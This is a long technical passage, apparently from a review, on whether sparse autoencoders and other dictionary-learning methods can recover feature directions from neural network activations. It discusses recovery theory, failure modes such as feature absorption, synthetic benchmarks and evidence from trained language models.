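Shrinking all the dot products leaves their order unchanged, so a threshold can still separate active from inactive features. On the original scale, a threshold of ½ is more than six standard deviations from both 0 and 1. If the interference is normally distributed, this threshold makes a mistake on about one input in 3,000. Reporting 1 above the threshold and 0 below it gives an R² above 0.999 from the same dot products. A threshold is nonlinear, but a neuron with a bias can approximate one. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues still applies,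 because the threshold will fail on certain rare inputs.

Detection is harder when features can be weakly active. Among a million inactive features, the largest false reading is typically about 0.39, so a feature with a value of 0.3 would not stand out. Someone who already knew it was active could still read its value to within about 0.08.

R² and detection therefore measure different senses in which features are "recoverable". A low linear R² means that no linear readout can reconstruct most feature values with an error that is small relative to their variance. A single neuron may still be able to detect a feature with a low R². For independent features, the best readout's R² values add up to d, so at most 2d features can have a linear R² of ½ or more, or about 6,100 of the million in the example. Correlated features can exceed this limit, as the months did in the networks of Prieto and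 colleagues.

A reader that can usually tell whether one particular feature is active may still be unable to list all the active features. With only 200 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference would be 0.32, and a threshold of ½ would correctly classify about 94% of a sample in which the feature was present half the time. But applying the same threshold to all million features would produce about 57,000 false positives on every input. Probes are often tested on balanced samples, which hide this problem.

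The bounds of Vompa and of Garg and colleagues support a stronger claim, because they limit the largest error across all features. If every feature is 0 or 1 and that error stays below ½, all the features can be read correctly together, either on typical inputs or on every input, depending on the theorem. Exact recovery by ℓ1 minimisation shows that the activation determines every feature value, but not that the next layer can read those values in one step. ℓ1 minimisation also requires the full list of directions, which nobody has for a trained language model.

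## Whether the directions can be found from activations alone

Someone studying a trained network has only its activations, and must work out the directions and the feature values together.

### The dictionary-learning problem

Dictionary learning takes a large collection of activations and looks for a dictionary of m directions u₁, …, u_m that can rebuild each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_m u_m, with at most k of the values z nonzero

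*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) writes the exact version of the problem as a matrix product, X = HV. Each row of X is an activation, the matching row of H holds its feature values, and the rows of V are the directions. The observer knows only X, and many pairs of H and V give the same X.

Reconstructing activations accurately isn't enough to identify the right directions and coefficients. In a d-dimensional space, any d orthogonal directions and their opposites can reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the network's features are. Each activation has a coordinate along each axis, and one of the two opposite directions can supply that coordinate with a nonnegative coefficient. The same is true after any rotation of these 2d directions.

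Limiting the number of active directions rules out most of these solutions. Suppose three features have orthogonal directions in three-dimensional space, and their values can be positive or negative. If only one is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines, one along each feature's direction. If two are active at a time, the activations lie on three planes, and each feature's direction is the line where two of the planes meet. If all three are usually active, the activations fill the space, and no lines or planes stand out.

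### When only one dictionary fits

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved that the directions are unique, apart from their order, sign and scale, under three conditions. First, any 2k of the directions must be linearly independent, which also makes k-sparse feature values unique when the directions are known. Second, the data must include at least k + 1 activations for every possible set of k features. Third, the feature values must be free of coincidences, so that k + 1 activations span exactly k dimensions if and only if they all come from the same k features. In principle, one can then find the directions by searching for groups of k + 1 activations that span only k dimensions. Each group spans the subspace of one set of k features, and the subspaces that share a feature intersect in its direction.

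Hillar and Sommer (2015) used a counting argument to rule out rival dictionaries of the same size. A rival has finitely many sets of k directions, so given enough activations from one set of k features, at least k of those activations must be combinations of the same k rival directions. These k activations span the features' subspace, so the k rival directions span it too. Repeating this for every set of k features shows that the two dictionaries share all these subspaces, and therefore the lines where they intersect.

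Both results need an enormous amount of data. In the previous section's example, with 20 active features out of a million, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of active features, and each must occur many times. Many of these sets also never occur in real text. Nearly all texts about dogs are about animals too, so an observer would rarely see "dog" in a set without "animal".

### Algorithms that provably find the directions

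Even when the directions are unique, finding them may be impractical. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Algorithms with guarantees therefore assume that features become active randomly and fairly independently.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) solved the case with as many directions as dimensions. In that case, each feature has a probe vector that reads it without interference from the others. If each feature is active with probability p, such a probe gives a nonzero reading on a share p of the inputs, while a probe that mixes two features does so on a share of about 2p. Searching for the probes with the sparsest readings therefore finds the features one by one. The proof covers inputs with up to roughly √d active features, where d is the number of dimensions. It doesn't extend to superposition, because a probe vector can usually be orthogonal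 to only d − 1 of the directions. When there are many more features than dimensions, most of them therefore affect any probe's readings.

Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) allowed more directions than dimensions. Their algorithm is a form of sparse coding, which has also been used to split word vectors into senses. It starts from rough guesses of the directions and finds the active features by thresholding dot products. The proof assumes that the number of features is at most a constant multiple of d, that the overlaps between directions are of order 1/√d, and that somewhat fewer than √d features are active. The last condition keeps interference small enough for the threshold to work, since the overlaps among k active features can cause interference of about k/√d.

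### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the separate search for feature values with a small trained network. For each latent j, it has a probe vector e_j, a constant β_j and a dictionary direction u_j. It processes an activation in two steps:

z_j = ReLU(e_j · (h − c) + β_j)

ĥ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_m u_m

The first step, the encoder, is a readout of the latents' values. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those values. The constant vector c accounts for whatever the activations have in common. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

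|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with strength λ. The directions u_j usually have length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

The penalty makes the values too low even if the directions are right. With one active feature of value f, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, and the best z is f − λ/2 instead of f. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only its first few latents, and from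 successively larger groups that include them, which encourages the first latents to represent common, general features.

### One pass or several

With the directions fixed, finding the values is the compressed sensing problem of the previous section. An iterative method keeps checking what it has failed to explain. With step size s, one such method repeats the update

z_j ← ReLU(z_j + s[u_j · (h − ĥ) − λ/2])

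where ĥ is the reconstruction from the current values. Starting from zero, with c = 0, the first update applies a ReLU to a dot product of h plus a constant. That is the same form as an SAE's encoder, so an ordinary SAE resembles an iterative method that stops after one step.

An example with three directions 120° apart shows what the later steps add. Suppose the first two features have the value 1 and the third is absent. With s = 1 and no penalty, the first update gives (½, ½, 0). This leaves half of the activation unexplained, so the second update gives (¾, ¾, 0) and the third gives (⅞, ⅞, 0). Each step halves the error. A one-pass encoder that uses these directions as probes returns only (½, ½, 0).

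Vompa argues that standard SAEs have the same limits as linear probes followed by a threshold. TopK compares the latents with each other, but it still relies on dot products computed in a single pass. The matching pursuit SAE instead chooses its latents one at a time, much as orthogonal matching pursuit does. Vompa proposes the IHT-SAE, which revises all its estimates several times and keeps the k largest after each revision.

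A better encoder can improve the estimated feature values without improving the directions. Even when interference is too large to estimate the values correctly from one activation, the errors can average out over millions of activations during training. An SAE might therefore find the right directions and still estimate the wrong values for many inputs.

### Recent theory for and against recovery

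Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a general argument for recovery in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They cite identifiability theory, which shows that a trained network represents the variables behind its data up to a linear map under certain conditions, including that the variables can be recovered from the activations and that all of them matter for the task. Compressed sensing then allows sparse coding to recover those variables, even if the map has reduced the number of dimensions. But a linear map to fewer dimensions is not invertible in general, so with superposition the argument already needs sparsity to meet the first of those conditions. Compressed sensing with a known map also doesn't show how to find an unknown one.

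Chen and colleagues search for the directions with a training method called bias adaptation, which adjusts each latent's constant β_j so that the latent is neither active too often nor always inactive. They prove that a simplified version of the method finds all the features if the activations are sparse, nonnegative sums drawn from their statistical model. They allow the number of features to grow as a power of d, whereas Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra limited it to a multiple of d. The proof shows that an SAE can recover features despite superposition, but applying it to a language model requires assuming that the model's activations follow the same statistics.

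Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study an SAE that has no bias terms or sparsity penalty and uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder. They conclude that it generally fails to recover the features unless the features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one. In one of their examples, three features whose directions are 120° apart have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

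The SAE in this example has the right directions but the wrong values, and the encoder causes only part of the error. Because the three directions sum to zero, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true values. Repeating the update from the previous subsection converges to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This recovers part of what the single pass lost, but no readout can recover the missing 0.3 from the activation alone.

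Cui and colleagues assume that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such directions, so their theorems cover at most two features per dimension. Their claims about the best solution also need exceptions if the encoder uses a ReLU. At the maximum of 2d, the features must lie along orthogonal axes and their opposites, and rotating the axes also gives zero loss, so the solution isn't unique. For three features at 120°, an SAE with four latents can rebuild every activation exactly by using two orthogonal axes and their opposites, while the true directions leave an error whenever two features are active. Without a penalty on using latents, adding more of them can therefore make the wrong directions fit better than the true ones.

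Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimization problem shared by many kinds of SAE has spurious solutions, which they use to explain why some latents never activate and others merge features.

### When sparsity favours the wrong directions

The sparsest description can be wrong. Suppose the features "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal unit representation vectors, a_animal and a_dog, and each feature's value is either 0 or 1. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, and a fifth of the texts about animals are about dogs. The activations are then a_animal + a_dog for texts about dogs and a_animal for texts about other animals.

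| | Correct directions | Merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | a_animal | a_animal |
| Second latent | a_dog | (a_animal + a_dog)/√2 |
| Active latents on a dog text | 2 | 1 |
| Average active latents per animal text | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average sum of values per animal text | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the merged one needs fewer active latents and has a lower penalty. A one-pass encoder can also implement it. The encoder's first probe is a_animal − a_dog, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

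Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) called this problem absorption. The "animal" latent still has the right direction, but it no longer responds to a fifth of the texts about animals. The "dog" latent responds to the right texts, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with a_dog. TopK doesn't penalize each active latent, but it can still favour the merged direction because merging frees a place for another feature.

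These activations can't rule out the merged dictionary, because they would be the same whether the network adds "dog" to "animal" or stores dogs with a separate vector that overlaps with "animal". Texts in which "dog" occurred without "animal" would distinguish the two. So would variation in how strongly each feature is active, because the activations for dog texts would no longer all lie along one line.

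SAEs can also merge features that occur independently. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) gave a toy network inputs with one feature from each of two pairs, such as one of two colours and one of two shapes. The network stored the features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the four combinations, such as "green circle", instead of the individual features. When the colour and shape were equally strong on each input, only one of five training runs found any of the original features.

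The size of the penalty explains this preference. If a colour has the value x and a shape the value y, the values along the original directions add up to x + y, while those along the combined directions, which lie at 45° to the originals, add up to √2 times the larger of x and y. The combined directions therefore have a penalty about 29% lower when x and y are equal, and about 6% lower on average when they vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. This fits the finding that making the strengths independent did not restore the original features.

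When a feature occurs alone, however, the combined directions raise the penalty by about 41%. If the features' strengths are independent, the original features should have the lower average penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. Yet Anders and colleagues found that SAEs still sometimes learned the combinations when 75% of inputs contained a single feature. This suggests that training can also get stuck in a solution that doesn't minimise the penalty.

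Anders and colleagues also tried penalising cosine similarity between the latents' directions. This didn't help, because the combined directions are as far apart from each other as the original ones. But two pairs of features are a special case, because they have as many combinations as features. Two sets of 100 features would have 10,000 combinations, each much rarer than the features themselves, and the authors expect SAEs to find the features in such cases.

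### Choosing the wrong sparsity level

Even without a penalty, a researcher has to choose how many latents may be active, usually without knowing how many features are. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and the value 1. Each occurs alone with probability α, and both occur together with probability β. If the SAE has two latents but may use only one at a time, tilting their directions towards each other makes the inputs with both features easier to rebuild. The best angle φ for the tilt satisfies

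tan 2φ = β/α

If the three cases are equally common, each direction tilts by 22.5°. If the features are independent and each is active 1% of the time, the tilt is about 0.3°. Too strict a limit therefore tilts the directions most when features often occur together.

If the limit on active latents is too loose, the reconstruction error no longer determines the directions. Suppose the two features never occur together, but the SAE may use two latents at once. Then any two directions in the features' plane that enclose both features between them can reconstruct every activation exactly with nonnegative values.

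Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded in *Sparse but wrong* (2025) that SAEs learn incorrect features when the number of active latents is wrong. In feature hedging, which has a similar cause, an SAE with too few latents overall can mix correlated features because one mixed direction may reduce the average error more than a correct direction for either feature.

### Tests with known directions

Researchers can test whether SAEs find the right directions by generating activations from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently with a probability of 0.625%, so 20 were active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and were set to use 20, matching the total number of features and the average number active.

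BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for other solutions. The result is still surprising, because the number of active features varied between inputs, which BatchTopK allows for and TopK does not.

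Wrong directions can explain so much variance because a large dictionary offers many ways to approximate an activation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If we repeatedly chose the best match and subtracted its contribution, and each round removed 12% of what remained, about 8% would be left after 20 rounds. Later rounds do somewhat worse, and a one-pass encoder can't search this way, but explaining 67% of the variance doesn't require the true directions.

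The test also makes values very hard to read. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in each dot product has a standard deviation of nearly half a typical feature value. By a rough calculation, even with the true directions, picking the 20 largest dot products would find only about seven of the 20 active features. TopK's success shows that training can find directions even when one pass can't reliably read the values. The test also lies outside the guarantee of Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, which holds only for fewer than about ten active features in 100 dimensions.

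In a second version of the test, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the 43% for nearly 99%. TopK may therefore have missed more than half of the features but few of those active on a typical input.

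### A benchmark with hierarchies and correlations

Data with independent features lacks the conditions that produce absorption. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes them, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active on a typical input. About 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. A specific feature also becomes stronger when its parent does, so one combined direction can often represent both with little error.

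Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They match each latent to the feature with the closest direction and check whether the latent is active exactly when the feature is. Precision is the share of a latent's activity that occurs when its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision.

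Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout with a threshold is therefore nearly good enough for those features, and most of the SAEs' errors must come from not having the labels. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because each probe used the threshold that gave it the best F1 on separate data, while an SAE latent counted as active whenever its value was above zero.

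The matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, improved its reconstruction but made the match worse. The calculation for random directions suggests that this happens because wrong directions can explain more of an activation in fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match accounts for about 5% of an activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. After 25 rounds at those rates, random directions would explain about 74% in 256 dimensions and 20% in 1,536. A better search for latent values makes wrong directions more useful for reconstruction, which weakens the training signal that would correct them.

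The benchmark also shows that SAEs can get better at finding directions while getting worse at reading values. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths vary more, the SAEs' directions became more accurate, but their F1 scores fell. Greater variation produces more strong activations, which make a direction easier to learn, and more weak ones, which are hard to distinguish from interference.

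The authors conclude that the SAEs are the bottleneck, because every feature in the benchmark has a direction by construction. But an SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, and mixing features can then lower the loss. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the chosen width, although an SAE that is too narrow for a language model would have the same problem.

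### Unseen combinations

A merged direction works as long as the features keep occurring together. If "dog" appeared without "animal", the merged latent would wrongly add "animal" to the reconstruction. Testing an SAE on combinations absent from its training data can therefore reveal errors that don't show up in reconstructions of ordinary data.

Vompa cites Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) for the finding that SAEs fail to generalise to new combinations of features, and suggests that the SAEs' one-pass encoders could be the reason. Wrong directions would produce the same failure. One way to find the cause is to keep the SAE's directions but compute the feature values with an iterative method. If the errors disappear, the encoder caused them. If they remain, the directions are probably wrong.

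### Why the recovery rates are not comparable

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They matched each direction to its closest counterpart and measured the average cosine between the true and learned directions. This average gives partial credit to directions that are nearly right, unlike the share of features above a cutoff of 0.8.

| Test | Features / dimensions | What the score measures | Results |
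|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 / 100 | Share of features recovered | TopK 99.9%, BatchTopK about 0.1% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 / 100 | Share of features recovered | TopK 43%, others 7–9% |
| Korznikov and colleagues on SynthSAEBench, 20 active latents | 16,384 / 768 | Average cosine with the closest match | TopK 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32, Matryoshka 0.31 |
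| The same, 100 active latents | 16,384 / 768 | Average cosine with the closest match | TopK 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49, Matryoshka 0.38 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 / 768 | F1 of each latent for its closest feature | Matryoshka about 0.88 |

Cosine similarity measures whether a latent has the right direction, while F1 measures how accurately it detects its feature, so a latent can score well on one and worse on the other. In the absorption example, the "animal" latent has a perfect cosine but an imperfect F1 because it misses a fifth of its texts. The "dog" latent detects every dog and has a perfect F1, but its cosine falls below the 0.8 cutoff.

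An SAE's score also depends on which features are counted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 study that trains 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and treats the other 12,288 separately. An SAE that found exactly those 4,096 would score 100% on that group but 25% on all 16,384 features.

Interference is also greater in the test with 100 dimensions, where a feature's largest overlap with any other is typically about 0.37, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. That test also has more than four times as many active features per dimension. The greater crowding makes values harder to read, while the hierarchies in SynthSAEBench favor merged directions, so neither test is simply a harder version of the other.

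The ranking of SAE designs depends on the details of training, even on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka design had the best latents, while Korznikov and colleagues found that it had the worst directions. The two groups used different measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their training for the benchmark. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs have many nearly inactive latents when only a few may be active at once, and reduced this problem by adding a loss term. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect an SAE's training as much as its design.

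## What has been recovered from trained networks

Nobody knows the true directions in a trained language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them as they can with synthetic data. Instead, they test whether people can tell what makes a latent active, whether editing it changes the model's output as expected, and whether a second dictionary also contains it. A dictionary with the wrong directions can pass some of these tests.

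### Latents that people can interpret

Two groups reported on SAEs for language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues studied small transformers, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. These neurons were hard to interpret; one, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations of the layer, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail.

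"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) set three criteria for a good dictionary: people can describe when each latent is active, changing the latent affects later layers in a way that fits the description, and the latents together account for much of what the layer does. The paper argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that the latents explained a substantial part of the layer. It also argued that several latents each had a specific effect on the output and matched no single neuron.

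A latent's effects on the output are useful evidence because SAE training uses only the activations. A latent could help reconstruct them and still have no intelligible effect on the output. If a latent is active on Korean text and also makes Korean words more likely to come next, the match is unlikely to be an accident of training.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid superposition by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each makes a different next token certain. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network's prediction is split among three tokens three quarters of the time, and its average loss is ¾ log 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the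 features, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The usual training loss can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even when superposition is impossible.

In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries for much larger models. The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-4. Google released more than 400 dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues say that producing them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. These projects showed that the method scales, but researchers have no better way to check whether the directions are right in a larger model.

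Tracing how latents contribute to a particular behaviour gives better evidence. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the researchers kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors in the calculation, and the model broke down when they removed those errors from its main stream of activations. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

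Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an 18-layer model. They replaced part of each layer with latents, ten million in all, that could act on several later layers. Weighted by strength, 61% of the influence they traced from input to output passed only through latents, and the other 39% passed through at least one reconstruction error.

Comparisons between models also support the view that latents capture something real. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that store the same n features in d dimensions, along independent random directions. If d is much smaller than n, common measures of similarity between the two sets of activations give only about d/n, even though the features would match perfectly if recovered. In pretrained vision and language models, SAE latents did match better across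 models than raw activations. Superposition predicts this result, but an SAE might also improve the match by discarding details on which the models differ. The same alternative explanation applies to the similar result of Bangachev and colleagues.

### Chess as a test with known properties

Board games allow a more direct test because their rules define exactly what a model should track. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games. The model is never shown a board, but 99.8% of its moves are legal, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on activations from its sixth layer.

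Two metrics score each SAE on a list of properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction first selects, for each property, every latent for which the property holds at least 95% of the time the latent is active. In new games, it predicts that the property holds whenever any of those latents is active, then compares the resulting board with the real one.

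| What the score comes from | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained model of the same design | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The low scores for the untrained model show that the dictionaries capture information the chess model learned. The high scores for the probes show that this information is linearly accessible, so the dictionaries miss much of what the activations contain.

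The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that the dictionaries often divide one property among several latents. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18, even though the ten together detect every such knight. A latent with perfect precision and an F1 of 0.48 detects about a third of a property's occurrences.

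Low coverage doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, though. The model might store common arrangements of pieces, in which case a latent for one arrangement would represent the model's features more accurately than a latent for one piece. Earlier work on the game Othello shows that results can depend heavily on which features researchers test for. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the colour of each disc from a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked if they were trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

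The model also has to represent the properties. Linear probes fell below an F1 of 0.95 on six of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins, and the dictionaries did worst on those concepts too. A property can also be easy to guess from the text alone. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, dictionaries reached a board reconstruction score of 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

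The chess model also provides some evidence of superposition. With twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Pawns can't stand on the first or last rank, which leaves 736, and at most 32 of them hold at once. The activations have only 512 dimensions, yet linear probes read the properties almost perfectly. The network thus seems to represent more of these sparse properties than it has dimensions. However, researchers chose the properties, and the positions of pieces are strongly correlated, so the network's own features could be fewer.

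### Dictionaries with random directions

Ordinary text has no such list of properties, so researchers usually test a latent with automated interpretability. One language model writes a description of the latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues checked how much this score depends on the learned directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but held some parts at or near random values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

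A high score is possible because the test uses only when a latent is active, not its direction. When it is active depends on the encoder's probe vector and threshold. Even if the directions are random, training the encoder can still produce probe vectors that respond to sensible groups of texts.

Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's probe vectors at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder, yet about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. This may be because a high threshold picks out a small region of the activation space, where many activations come from similar texts. Heap and colleagues (2025) also obtained interpretable latents from transformers with random weights. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has a corresponding feature.

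Editing a latent should be a stricter test, since the result depends on the latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues took a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latent values with those of "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

In one set of runs, each direction started at random, and its cosine similarity with that starting point had to stay at or above a set minimum. The table's second column gives the length of the part that training could change, which is one for an unconstrained direction.

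| Minimum cosine with the random start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start do as well at editing as fully trained ones. They calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature, but it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature orthogonal to its start. That is a strong overlap, since two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Frozen directions do clearly worse at editing, and most of the improvement over them comes from a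 learned part no longer than 0.31.

The editing result therefore shows that a dictionary can be useful when its directions are only roughly correct, not that random directions are good enough. The detection result is more damaging because completely frozen directions score 0.67 and fully trained ones only 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The editing test is also not very informative in a later layer of Gemma or in Llama 3 8B, where every version scored close to 0.5.

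Makelov and colleagues found a larger difference on a more specific task. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Replacing an activation with one from a different sentence changes the model's answer, and they tried to produce the same change by editing only a few latents. A dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained dictionaries, so a dictionary's directions must matter for this kind of control.

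Precise control doesn't require latents that correspond to single features. One property in this task, which of the two names comes first, has only two values. In the dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues, this property was split across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common theme.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

If a dictionary contained the network's own directions, retraining it from different random weights should recover the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that retraining often fails to do so. Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) found much better agreement between small dictionaries for GPT-2, where 94% of the 3,072 latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other with a cosine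 of at least 0.7. By chance, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.13. The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and training method, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. We would expect this if the activations determine a subspace but not the directions within it.

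So the 30% figure probably exaggerates how much changes between runs, at least if Llama behaves similarly. But dictionaries with different latents can work equally well, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Agreement between runs does not show that a latent is correct either. If sparsity favours a merged direction for "animal" and "dog", every run may learn it.

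A further problem is that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. In larger dictionaries, Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. They interpreted these as finer features, but splitting a feature can also lower the training loss when there are no finer features to find. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only add what smaller ones lack. They took the latents from a larger dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

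To test whether the latents of a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be broken down further, researchers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the first one's 49,152 directions. The second SAE explained 55% of their variance using about four latents per direction. For example, it broke the direction for "Einstein" down into parts related to scientists, Germany and fame. The four best-fitting directions from a set of 2,304 random ones in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain only about 6%, so the first SAE's directions share parts.

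This may be the same effect that produced "green circle" latents in the toy network, where one latent for a combination incurred a lower sparsity penalty than two for its parts. It could also mean that the network itself has a direction for Einstein that overlaps with those for scientists and Germany. The second SAE was trained only on the directions, and nobody tested which explanation fits how the network uses them.

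Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found a more stable number of parts by breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. When they allowed their method between half and four times its usual number of parts, the number it used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active latents in comparable dictionaries grew with dictionary size. So far they have tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the Gemma models.

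### Latents compared with ordinary probes

If a dictionary had a latent with the right direction and an accurate reading for every feature, it should detect any concept the network stores as a feature at least as well as a probe does. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two in four conditions where a ready-made set of meaningful latents might help: scarce labels, unbalanced labels, partly wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In all four, probes that used SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, although they did better on some datasets. Adding latents to a collection of other methods didn't reliably improve its results either.

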